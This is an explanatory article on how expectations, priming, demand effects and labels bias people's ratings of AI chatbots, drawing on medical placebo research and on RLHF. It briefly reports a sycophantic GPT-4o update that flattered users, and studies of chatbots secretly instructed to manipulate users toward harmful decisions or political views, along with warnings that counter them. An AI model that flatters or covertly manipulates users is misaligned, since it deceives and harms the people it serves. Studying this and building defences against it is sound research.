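# How users' expectations bias human evaluations of AI: placebo and priming effects

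## Human ratings of AI and the placebo effect

People's expectations of an AI system can change how they judge it. Suppose two people use the same chatbot to draft the same kind of letter, but a researcher has told one that it is the company's flagship model and the other that it is an outdated version, soon to be retired. Afterwards, the first person rates the chatbot's competence six out of seven and the second rates it four. Two ratings prove little, since people differ in taste and a chatbot's answers vary. But if several hundred people use the same chatbot, the researcher assigns the descriptions at random, and the gap persists between the two groups' average ratings, then the description caused it.

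This matters because much of what developers and researchers believe about AI systems comes from asking people. The simplest method is to have people rate a system after using it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training chatbots, gives a typical scale from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply is a cruder version. Another method is to show a person two replies to the same question and ask which is better. Some developers offer five grades of preference with a tie in the middle and others offer eight grades and no tie, but for training they commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss. Arena, a public website, ranks models by visitors' choices between replies that are not labelled with the models' names.

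The remaining kind of evaluation is the randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with an AI, with a different AI or without one, and then record outcomes such as how many problems they solve or whether their depression lifts. An uplift study is a randomised trial that compares what people can do with and without access to an AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, lists uplift trials among its evidence on catastrophic risk in the September 2026 system card (a public account of a model's testing) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. One question in the card is whether the model would help someone with basic technical training to make a biological weapon.

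### How human choices train a chatbot

Choices between replies also shape the next model, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer first trains a language model to answer questions rather than merely continue the text. People then compare pairs of replies, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores a reply to a given question higher if it is the sort people tend to prefer. The usual version uses the Bradley–Terry model to convert the gap between two scores into a probability. If replies A and B score *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Finally, the chatbot produces many replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts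 the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method with 40 contractors. The contractors preferred the output of a small model trained this way to that of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

Developers still use human preferences to train models, although RLHF is now only one part of what they do after initial training, and Lambert reports that the fastest-moving methods use tasks with checkable answers instead of human opinion. Anthropic still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. Ordinary users also contribute, mostly without thinking of it as evaluation. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, after training that included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs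 down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so the company released it. The model turned out to flatter people and endorse their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Expectation did not cause this problem (the company points to a taste for agreeable answers), but the case shows how directly users' reactions can affect a model's behaviour, and reactions caused by a label would affect it in the same way.

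### The placebo effect, and what else improves

Medical researchers have worried about the effects of expectation for much longer than computer scientists have. A placebo is a treatment with no active part, such as a sugar pill. The placebo effect is a change in a person's experience or performance caused by expecting a benefit rather than by any active part of the treatment. In *The concept of placebo/nocebo response and effect*, Benedetti (2025) adds learning as another cause. Someone whose pain has often faded after taking a white tablet may find that it also fades after taking an inert white tablet. He also notes that a high price or a brand label can strengthen the effect. Launch announcements for new AI models may similarly influence how users experience them.

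Patients who take a placebo usually get better, but much of their improvement has nothing to do with the placebo. Colds and sore backs get better on their own. Some improvement is also due to regression to the mean. Chronic symptoms fluctuate, and people tend to see a doctor, and so to join a trial, when their symptoms are at their worst. The next measurement will then probably be better with or without treatment. To separate these causes from the placebo effect, a trial needs a group that gets neither the treatment nor the placebo. In a hypothetical trial, doctors randomly assign people with back pain to three groups and ask them to score their pain from 0 to 10.

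| Group | Pain at the start | Pain after a month | Improvement | Where the improvement comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 7 | 6 | 1 | natural recovery, regression to the mean |
| Placebo | 7 | 5 | 2 | the same, plus the placebo effect |
| Drug | 7 | 3 | 4 | the same, plus the placebo effect and the drug's own effect |

The placebo effect is the difference between the placebo group and the untreated group, so it is 1 point and not 2. The drug's own effect is the difference between the drug group and the placebo group, 2 points. Without the untreated group, the doctors might credit the placebo with twice what it did. Without the placebo group, they would credit the drug with 3 points. (The subtraction assumes that expectation adds as much to a real drug as to a sugar pill, which is convenient and may not be exactly true.)

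Benedetti uses "placebo response" for the whole improvement in the placebo group, 2 points in the example, and "placebo effect" for the part that psychology explains. Few writers make this distinction. In *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009) searched the website of the *BMJ*, a medical journal, for "placebo effect" and found the two confused in 90% of the articles. In studies of AI, the equivalent of natural recovery is practice. People tend to do better on their second batch of puzzles than on their first, so a study that introduces the AI between the two batches will make the AI look good.

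### The size of an effect

Pain scores, puzzle counts and seven-point ratings do not share a unit, so researchers often convert differences into Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far individual scores typically lie from their mean):

*d* = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

If people who hear "flagship" rate a chatbot 5.3 on average, people who hear "outdated" rate it 4.7, and the standard deviation is 1.2, then *d* = 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who wanted a medium effect to be one that a careful observer could see with the naked eye (*The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*). Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls the values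 arbitrary and notes that a treatment that reliably lowered suicide rates with a *d* of only 0.1 would matter a great deal. He recommends comparing an effect with others in the same literature and, if possible, explaining what it means in practice. He also describes a measure that is easier to understand but seldom used, the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. For a *d* of 0.5 that chance is about 64%, compared with 50% if there were no effect, so in about 36% of random pairs the person who heard "outdated" would like the chatbot better than the person who heard "flagship".

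Values of *d* call for some caution when each participant tries both conditions. Researchers may then divide the difference in means by the standard deviation of participants' individual differences between the conditions, which gives a larger *d* from the same means if people's two scores are strongly correlated.

Krogsbøll and colleagues pooled 37 trials, with 2,900 patients, that each had an untreated group, a placebo group and a treated group. Most of the treatments were psychological or physical, such as hypnosis and acupuncture, and only five trials tested drugs. Untreated patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations, placebo patients by 0.44 and treated patients by 1.01, with a correction for small samples. Natural improvement therefore accounted for about 24% of the treated patients' improvement and the placebo effect for about 20%, which leaves a little over half for the treatment.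 Results varied by condition. In insomnia, untreated patients did not improve, while in acute pain they improved as much as those on placebo.

Even the 20% may overstate the placebo effect. Untreated patients know they are untreated, so they may feel short-changed and describe their symptoms more negatively, while patients given a pill may exaggerate their progress to please the doctor. Krogsbøll and colleagues raise both possibilities. Similar biases could affect an AI study that gives one group an impressive new assistant and the other group nothing.

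### Expecting harm

The nocebo effect is the opposite of the placebo effect, in that expecting something to go badly makes the experience or the performance worse. The physician W. P. Kennedy introduced the word in 1961, from the Latin for "I shall harm". *The Nocebo Effect* (Colloca, 2023) describes a heart-disease trial in which some patients read a consent form that warned of stomach and bowel trouble. These symptoms, and decisions to quit the treatment, rose about six times as much among them as among patients whose forms lacked the warning. The comparison was retrospective, so other differences between the patients may have contributed.

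A more tightly controlled example comes from statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects and sent each of them twelve bottles, one for each month of a year. Four held statins, four held identical placebos and four were empty. Every day the participants scored their symptoms from 0 to 100 on a phone. The average was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin, so the placebo produced about nine-tenths of the increase seen with the statin. Participants also stopped taking the placebo early in 38 of 221 placebo months because they could not tolerate the symptoms. The proportion surely does not hold for everybody who takes statins, since the trial admitted only people who had already quit them over side effects. But their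 prior expectations also make the trial a useful comparison for AI, which many people now approach with firm opinions.

### Reports, measurements and blinding

Expectations can affect some outcomes more than others. Subjective outcomes are those a person reports or judges, such as pain, trust in a chatbot or the feeling of having worked well. Researchers measure objective outcomes, such as the time a task took or the number of errors in it, without relying on anyone's opinion. Clinical trials have found placebo effects mainly in what patients report, especially pain. Ratings of a chatbot and choices between two replies are subjective. An expert's grade for an essay is also largely subjective, even though the expert is not a participant. A grader who knows which essays had help from an AI may mark them differently for that reason.

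The usual protection is blinding, which means keeping participants or assessors from knowing which treatment or system they face. The guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* credits Benjamin Franklin with the first scientific use of it. Franklin blindfolded people so that they could not tell when he was applying mesmerism, a fashionable eighteenth-century healing technique, and so showed it to be a sham. Blinding matters most for outcomes such as pain and is unlikely to matter for outcomes such as death, which depend little on the assessor's opinion. The term "double blind" is ambiguous, so it is safer to ask who was blinded. The guideline cites a survey of 200 trials described as double blind, which found 18 different combinations of people blinded. About one trial in five had not blinded the participants, the carers or those who collected the data.

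Without blinding, expectation easily becomes a confound, a factor that differs between the compared groups along with the one under study, so that the effects of the two can be confused. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*, a review of how researchers test treatments delivered by software, gives the example of a waiting-list control, in which one group receives an app while the other waits for it. This design controls for natural recovery and regression to the mean, but the group with the app also has reason to expect to feel better. If it does feel better, the trial cannot show whether the app or the expectation was responsible.

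*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) argues that tests of AI systems are also vulnerable to placebo effects. Participants can often tell the new system from the old one, and the instructions may tell them which is which. Placebo controls are routine in medicine but were not the norm in human-computer interaction. A search of a large computing library found 27 relevant publications, of which four had used a placebo control. Such controls are harder to create for a chatbot than for a pill, because participants would immediately notice a chatbot that does nothing.

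The analogy with medicine has another limit. A tablet contains the same dose whatever the patient thinks of it, but a chatbot's replies depend on what the user types. Someone who believes the model is outdated may ask a careless question, get a poor answer and rate it accordingly. The low rating is then a fair judgment of the reply, but the user's expectation contributed to it by making the question worse.

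## Expectation, priming, demand and source labels told apart

Suppose researchers tell a randomly chosen half of their participants that a chatbot cares about its users, then have everyone use the same chatbot. The participants who were told this rate it as warmer. This description is a priming statement, which participants receive before using an AI and which is meant to shape their beliefs about it. Because the groups were chosen at random, the statement caused the difference in ratings, but there are at least four plausible explanations of how.

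Participants may have expected care and then experienced it. An expectancy is a belief about how a system will behave or how well one will do with it. A bland reply such as "that sounds hard" may feel kind to someone who expects kindness and mechanical to someone who does not. If so, participants who gave high ratings were honestly reporting a better experience, and the description worked as a placebo.

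The word "caring" may instead have activated the idea of care without people noticing, so that they saw kindness more readily in whatever came next. Psychologists traditionally call this priming.

The participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. Cues that let participants guess this are called demand characteristics. Telling participants that "this chatbot cares about its users" and then asking how caring it was is a fairly obvious cue.

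Finally, the participants may have treated the description as evidence, since ten minutes of chat reveal only so much about a system and the researchers presumably know more. Someone who reasons like this might find the conversation a little flat and still give it a five because people who know the system think well of it. The belief would then change the rating without changing the experience. A source label, which states who or what produced a text ("AI", "human", a model's name), can work in the same way, because an informed reader can infer something about a model's likely quality from its name.

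### What would separate the four explanations

Several of these processes can operate in the same person, but they predict different things when researchers change the conditions of the study.

| Why the rating rose | If ratings are anonymous | If accurate answers earn money | If researchers measure behaviour | If researchers withdraw the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People expected care and experienced it | Gap remains | Gap remains | People who felt cared for talk longer or confide more | Much of the gap remains, because the pleasant experience did happen |
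| The idea of care became active unnoticed | Gap remains | Gap remains | Slight changes, perhaps also towards people and things other than the AI | Withdrawal itself does little, but the gap fades with time |
| People guessed the researchers' wishes | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks | Changes mainly where the desired behaviour is obvious and costs little | Gap vanishes, or reverses if people think the researchers now want that |
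| People used the description as evidence | Gap remains | Gap remains and may grow | Changes in decisions that depend on quality, such as whether to take advice | Gap vanishes, if people can subtract the description from their judgment |

If participants given different descriptions still rate differently when paid for accuracy, that is evidence against demand, but it does not show that anyone's experience changed. Nobody can check whether a user felt cared for, so researchers have to reward something they can check, such as agreement with experts who never heard the description. A participant who believes the description then has a financial reason to rely on it.

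Withdrawing the description is more informative. The researchers tell participants that a coin toss chose it, then ask them to rate the chatbot again. People who had used the description as evidence should now disregard it. But any remaining gap in ratings may also reflect real differences in the replies, since expectations affect what users type. The announcement is also a cue, because it suggests that the researchers want people to change their answers.

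### Two meanings of "priming"

Priming research began with word recognition. People recognise "nurse" as a word faster after seeing "doctor" than after seeing "airplane". *On the psychology of environmental preferences* summarises the usual explanation, which is that memory resembles a web of linked concepts, and activity in one spreads to its neighbours. Social psychologists then proposed that the same mechanism could subtly affect how people judge and act, without their noticing.

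In AI studies, priming means telling participants openly that the system is caring, advanced or unreliable. They can believe the statement, doubt it or reason from it. This makes it much closer to a doctor's remark about a pill than to unconscious priming, where the cue might be a word hidden in a puzzle. Unconscious priming of behaviour has a poor record of replication, and readers who know this may wrongly discount the AI studies because they use the same term.

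In the best-known case, an experiment published in 1996, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows asked students to unscramble sentences, some of which, for some students, contained words associated with old age. Those students afterwards walked down the corridor more slowly, apparently without knowing why. Researchers had repeated the result only twice, neither time exactly, when *Behavioral Priming* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2012) described two new attempts.

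In their first experiment, hidden infrared sensors timed 120 Brussels students as they walked the same 9.75 metres as in the original study. The puzzles came in sealed envelopes, so the experimenters did not know who had which version. There was no real difference in average time between students who had worked with the old-age words (6.27 seconds) and the others (6.39 seconds).

The second experiment used 50 new students and ten experimenters, who this time knew which version each student had. In an hour-long briefing, the team convinced half the experimenters that the old-age words would slow people down and the other half that the words would speed people up. Each experimenter's first "participant" was an accomplice who walked as predicted. The experimenters also timed everyone by hand because they had been told that the sensors were unreliable.

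| What the experimenter expected | Timed by | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

According to the sensors, the old-age words slowed students down only when the experimenter expected them to. Experimenters who expected the words to speed students up recorded faster times on the stopwatch, but the sensors showed no such change. The experimenters' beliefs therefore affected both the students' behaviour and the measurement of it. Expecting faster walking did not produce it, however, and Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words and the experimenter's manner had to suggest the same behaviour to affect walking speed. This is tentative, because there were only about a dozen students in each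 combination of words and experimenter expectation. It is also doubtful that the priming was unconscious, because students who had seen the old-age words picked the elderly person from four pictures of social groups more often than chance would predict.

Klein, one of the Brussels team, and others then looked at the method sections of papers in two leading psychology journals. They found very little about what might have shaped the experimenters' expectations, and suggested that this helps explain why replications fail. A chatbot study that runs entirely online has no experimenter in the room whose behavior could cue participants, but its instructions can still reveal the hypothesis.

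### The good subject

The idea of demand characteristics came out of research on hypnosis. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, describes a failed search for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it unless hypnotised. His team gave people about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and promised to return eventually. After five and a half hours the experimenter gave up. The team then told people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still carried on for hours. Participants said afterwards that it must have been a test of endurance or something similar. These trials were informal, with three or four people in each group.

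Orne thought that volunteers shared the experimenter's hope that the study would contribute to science, and so wanted to be "good subjects" whose behaviour would support the hypothesis. To do that, they had to work out the hypothesis from clues such as campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. He pointed out that when a test is given twice with some treatment in between, even the dullest student realises that the researchers expect a change. The same applies to a study in which people rate a chatbot, read something about it and rate it again.

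This need not involve lying. Orne believed that people mostly respond to such cues unconsciously, and he suspected that cues are strongest when they convey a study's purpose without making it obvious. When the purpose is obvious, people may try so hard to be honest that the bias reverses.

One of Orne's experiments shows how hard it is to tell demand from expectation. Volunteers spent four hours alone in a comfortable, well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. Some had signed release forms and could press a red panic button, as if they were in a study of sensory deprivation. Ten others had no button and were told they were controls. On 13 of 14 measures, the two groups differed in the direction expected from real sensory deprivation, although only six of the differences passed a lenient test of significance. Orne attributed this to demand. But people who see a panic button may also expect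 to feel strange and then actually feel that way, which would be a nocebo effect. The design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Asking participants afterwards what they thought the study was about is of limited help. They know that a correct guess may disqualify their data, and the experimenter doesn't want to lose the data either. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance". *The good-subject effect* (2008) reports that participants tended to confirm a hypothesis they knew about, depending partly on their attitude to the experimenter, and that questions meant to detect such knowledge may miss it. A manipulation check, which tests whether participants noticed or believed what the researchers told them, has a related weakness, because a participant who is playing along will say they believed it.

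### How large demand effects are

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) measured experimenter demand by deliberately creating it. In seven online experiments, about 19,000 people each completed one of eleven standard economics tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing it or pressing keys for ten minutes. Some participants read a weak cue saying that the researchers expected people with these instructions to give, invest or work more than they normally would, while others read the same cue with "less" in place of "more". A strong cue began "You will do us a favor if".

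With the weak cue, the average gap between people pushed to respond higher and people pushed to respond lower was 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks the gap was not clearly different from zero. With the strong cue, the average gap was 0.6, with a range of 0.23 to 1.06. When people did a task without a cue and then with a strong one, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move and 5% moved in the opposite direction. De Quidt and colleagues argue that even the weak cue is more explicit than the hints in a typical study, so demand effects in most studies should be smaller than 0.13 standard deviations.

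People might be expected to indulge researchers less when doing so costs them money, but in the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, choices with real money at stake responded to the cues about as much as hypothetical choices did. Pay made the expected difference only in the key-pressing task, and only for the strong cue, which had about 3.5 times as much effect on unpaid workers as on those earning a cent per 100 points. The stakes were low throughout, so a label effect that persists when participants can earn a small bonus may still be a demand effect. De Quidt and colleagues also compared their cues with five earlier studies of giving, four of which had varied how anonymous the giver was. Those manipulations reduced giving by about 21% on average, close to the 17% difference between the two versions of the weak cue. This comparison is only suggestive, because anonymity can also make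 people less generous for other reasons.

In a comparison between conditions, demand does harm only if it differs between them:

observed effect = true effect + (demand in condition 1 − demand in condition 0)

If both groups inflate their answers equally, the inflation cancels out when the groups are compared. Random assignment cannot guarantee this, because the treatment itself may hint at the answer the researchers expect. De Quidt and colleagues imagine a man who would normally give away $4 in either of two versions of a game. He thinks one version is about generosity and gives $5, then thinks the other is about selfishness and gives nothing. The measured effect is $5, although the true effect is zero. A study that describes a chatbot as caring to one group and manipulative to another runs the same risk, because the two descriptions invite opposite answers.

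Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether demand changes the difference between conditions. In five surveys with more than 12,000 people, they reran five well-known political science designs, including one that tested whether people prefer a news story when it comes from an outlet friendly to their party. Before the experiment, a random subset of participants read either a hint about the hypothesis or an explicit statement of it. The researchers subtracted the treatment effect among uninformed participants from the effect among informed ones. If participants like to help researchers confirm their hypotheses, the result should be positive. It was generally indistinguishable from zero, and the one borderline result was negative and did not recur.

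The researchers then offered 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about using force against a democracy and by about five points in one about welfare. The bonus did not increase the effect in samples from the survey company Qualtrics.

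One explanation for these null results is that participants were not reading carefully. About a third of the uninformed participants could pick the hypothesis from a list, and in the first survey an explicit statement raised the proportion by only 14 to 19 percentage points. Mummolo and Peterson treat inattention as one protection against demand effects in survey experiments. *Hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention*, a 2019 post on a statistics blog, relays the less comforting interpretation that there is no demand effect because participants never took in the message. Inattention would also weaken the effect of any description of an AI, so it offers little reassurance about participants who did read the description.

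The newest test largely avoids this objection. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) repeated the money-sharing task with the weak cue and checked what participants thought the hypothesis was. Of those who read that the researchers expected more giving, 57% thought the hypothesis was that people would give a large share, compared with 7% of those who read the opposite. Yet the first group gave 35 cents of their dollar and the second gave 31, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across this and two other experiments, on a moral dilemma and on political attitudes, with 2,252 people in all, the pooled results were inconsistent with an effect larger than a Cohen's *d* of 0.20 in either direction.

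Coles, Wyatt and Frank (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, pooled 252 effects from 52 studies and found an average shift of 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis. The effects varied widely, and they would expect the effect in a new study to fall between −0.46, a moderate shift against the hypothesis, and 0.89, a large one in its favour. Most of the studies took place in person with students, and the effects were smaller online. Economists are less concerned. In their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that the likely impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it.

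In a typical online study of AI labels, demand could therefore easily account for a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, but probably not one of 0.5. Its effect could be larger than these experiments suggest, because they all used explicit cues, which Orne thought were the less effective kind. People also have fairly settled views about money, animals and political parties. Woodley and colleagues acknowledge that more ambiguous judgments may be easier to influence, and how caring a chatbot seemed is a highly ambiguous judgment.

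### When a description is good evidence

Giving weight to a description can be reasonable. Bayesian inference, the standard account of how to combine old beliefs with new evidence, shows how much weight the description deserves.

Let *q* be the chatbot's true warmth on a seven-point scale. From the description, the rater expects it to be about *m*, give or take a standard deviation of *τ*. A conversation then leaves an impression *x*, which equals *q* plus random error with a standard deviation of *σ*. If both uncertainties follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the best estimate of *q* is a weighted average:

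estimate = *w* · *m* + (1 − *w*) · *x*, where *w* = *σ*² / (*σ*² + *τ*²)

The weight *w* on the prior belief grows with *σ*, the noise in the impression. The description should not affect the rating if the rater can judge the chatbot's warmth perfectly from the conversation, because *σ* is then zero, but as the conversation becomes almost uninformative, *w* approaches 1 and the rating should roughly match the description.

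Suppose one rater is told that the chatbot is caring and expects a 6, while another is told that it is purely mechanical and expects a 4. Both are uncertain by one point (*τ* = 1), and the same conversation gives both an impression of 5.

| Noise in the impression (*σ*) | Weight on the description (*w*) | Rating after "caring" | Rating after "mechanical" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
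| 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |

Both raters reason correctly in every row. The gap is *w* times the two-point difference in their expectations, so the same pair of descriptions has four times the effect when quality is hard to see as when it is easy. Labels should therefore matter more for a chatbot's empathy or the soundness of its legal advice than for whether its code runs.

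In the model, the gap also shrinks with use. After *n* independent conversations the error variance falls to *σ*²/*n*. With *σ* = 2, the weight on the description drops from 0.8 after one conversation to 0.5 after four and 0.2 after sixteen. But if the expectation changes the experience itself, so that believing in the chatbot's warmth adds half a point to every impression and disbelieving subtracts half a point, the gap settles at one point however long people use it. Measuring the gap after long use is therefore another way to tell whether people treat the description as evidence or it changes their experience.

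People sometimes have to judge a prediction without any evidence of its quality. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2024) had 238 people play a simulated investment game and then gave them fictitious predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI, from astrology or from a personality test. People with a favourable attitude to AI, and people who believed in the paranormal, tended to find the predictions more credible. In the model's terms, *w* was close to 1, so the ratings mostly reflected people's prior beliefs. It is reasonable to rely on a prior when there is no other evidence, but the prior itself may still be a poor basis for judging software, as a belief in the paranormal is.

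In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) showed people the figures for small falls in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. The question mentioned either President Obama or the Republican Congress. Because people could see the numbers, the name should have told them almost nothing more, yet they rated the same changes about 5 to 10 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the question named the opposing party. Whether a small fall counts as "about the same" is partly a matter of taste, so bias may not explain the whole difference, but it looks much more like bias than inference.

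Relying on a description is sound if such descriptions tend to be true, if the rater weights the description according to how little they could see for themselves, and if they count it only once. Suppose that, in the middle row of the table, hearing "caring" has already raised the rater's impression from 5 to 5.5. A rater who does not realise this will average 5.5 with the expected 6 and answer 5.75 instead of the correct 5.5.

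A rater can meet all of these conditions and still mislead the researchers. In an experiment, descriptions are assigned at random, so they carry no information about the chatbot, but the participants cannot know that. Adding participants does not remove the bias. If the true warmth is 5 and a thousand people hear "caring" under the conditions of the middle row, their individual errors will cancel, but their average will settle at 5.5 because they all share the same prior. A judgment that includes the description may well be the best available to somebody deciding whether to use the chatbot, but a researcher comparing two chatbots needs the impression alone. In principle, the researcher can recover it by subtracting *w* · *m* from the rating and dividing by 1 − *w*, but that requires knowing how much each rater trusted the description, which ordinary rating forms do not record.

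## Being told that an AI is caring or manipulative

The best-known experiment on descriptions of an AI's motives is reported in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, by Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023). The researchers randomly assigned 310 people to hear one of three priming statements, then asked them to talk to a mental health chatbot for up to half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What It Says*, in Scientific American, and *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, from MIT News, describe what the statements conveyed and how many people accepted them.

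| Statement | What participants heard | Share who accepted it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | The chatbot has empathy and cares about your wellbeing | 88% |
| No motives | The chatbot is an ordinary text-completion program | 79% |
| Manipulative | The chatbot will deceive you, and is only nice in order to sell you a service | 44% |

Half of each group talked to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and the other half talked to ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple rules. This made six combinations of statement and chatbot, with about 52 people in each.

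Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) gives 24% instead of 44% as the share of people who believed the AI was manipulative after being told so. Neither account explains the difference, but by either figure, most of these people did not believe what they were told.

### What the random assignment supports

People who heard that the chatbot was caring rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective than people in the other two groups did, Axios reports. They also rated its mental health advice higher, even though the statements were about the chatbot's motives and not its competence. The researchers assigned the statements at random, so the statements caused these differences, through one or more of the four routes described in the previous section.

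Pataranutaporn and colleagues state the main result differently in their abstract. They report that people who *perceived* a caring motive also perceived the chatbot as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. The researchers could not assign the perceived motive and asked about it after the conversation, so this result is a correlation. A good conversation may have led people both to give high ratings and to conclude that the chatbot cared.

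A made-up example shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Suppose the statements have no effect. Half of the conversations go well, and people rate them 6 out of 7, while the other half go badly and get a 4. After a good conversation, 80% of people decide that the chatbot was caring and 20% that it was manipulative. After a bad one, the proportions are reversed.

- Average rating among people who perceived care: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6
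- Average rating among people who perceived manipulation: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4
- Average rating in each group as randomly assigned: 5.0

Sorting people by what they perceived gives a gap of 1.2 points, although neither the statement nor the belief affected the ratings. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of tools that warn users about manipulative chatbots, reports a similar problem in its data. People who trusted AI more reported noticing less manipulation, but the researchers measured trust after the task, when the conversation or the warnings could already have changed it.

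Researchers can use a randomised statement to estimate the effect of the belief itself. Suppose the caring group's ratings average 0.6 points above the manipulative group's, and that 88% of the first group but only 30% of the second end up believing that the chatbot cares. The statement then changed the belief of 58% of people. If it affects ratings only through that belief, those people account for the whole 0.6 points, so the belief raises their ratings by about 0.6 / 0.58, or roughly one point. Economists call this an instrumental variable estimate. Demand characteristics would make it invalid, because a participant can guess that a high rating is expected and give one without believing that the chatbot cares.

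### Why fewer people accepted the warning

The percentages in the table include people who would have thought the chatbot caring or manipulative whatever they were told, so they don't directly measure how persuasive each statement was. The closest baseline is the group told that the chatbot had no motives. Since 79% of them agreed, at most 21% can have thought it caring, and at most 21% manipulative. Compared with that group, the caring statement raised belief in a caring chatbot by at least 67 percentage points, while the manipulative statement raised belief in a manipulative one by 23 to 44 points. The caring statement therefore had a larger effect relative to the neutral statement, but the asymmetry might look different relative to people told nothing, because being told "no motives" also changes what people believe.

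One explanation is that people are inclined to think well of AI, which MIT News compares with the way people try to see the good in each other. A later experiment gives this some support. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. Participants who received no warning rated their agreement that the chatbot had good intentions at an average of 5.0 on a seven-point scale.

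Ruby Liu, one of the lead researchers on the 2023 study, has a different explanation. She told MIT News that giving participants the negative statement was "priming them to form their own opinion". People who hear that a chatbot is deceitful have more reason to watch it closely than people who hear that it is caring. If the chatbot then seems fairly harmless, they will reject the statement. Liu told The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, that many people in the negative group ended up describing the chatbot's motive as caring or saying it had none (*Silicon Souls*, 2023).

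The statement may also have been hard to believe. Participants in a university study might reasonably doubt that the researchers would give them a malicious mental health chatbot. The statement predicted that the chatbot would be nice, so friendliness could not disprove it, but half an hour without a sales pitch would count against it. The statement was false, so the participants who rejected it were right, and they were arguably better judges than the 88% who accepted that the chatbot, a text predictor, cared about them.

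Experiments with true warnings help to choose between these explanations. In Smith and colleagues' study, about half of the participants saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply saying that it could be manipulative. From then on, the interface labeled each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and participants could click the label to highlight the relevant words and read how they might influence the reader. The labels were reliable because the chatbot planned each tactic before writing and the interface had access to the plan.

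| | Without disclosures | With disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the chatbot had good intentions (seven-point scale) | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Movement towards the belief the chatbot was promoting (100-point scale) | 15.3 | 3.3 |

The fall in perceived good intentions is large (*d* = −0.84). People will evidently think badly of a chatbot when shown evidence, so a default assumption of good intentions cannot fully explain the 44%. The comparison with the 2023 study is loose, however, because these disclosures were true, detailed and repeated, and they arrived during the conversation instead of before it.

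Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning similar to a priming statement. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot tried to change participants' political views, on housing policy in the first and on one of fifteen topics in the second. Before the conversation, a random subset read a short warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate". Without a warning, opinions moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's position. Warnings reduced this shift by about 48%. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side their chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference.

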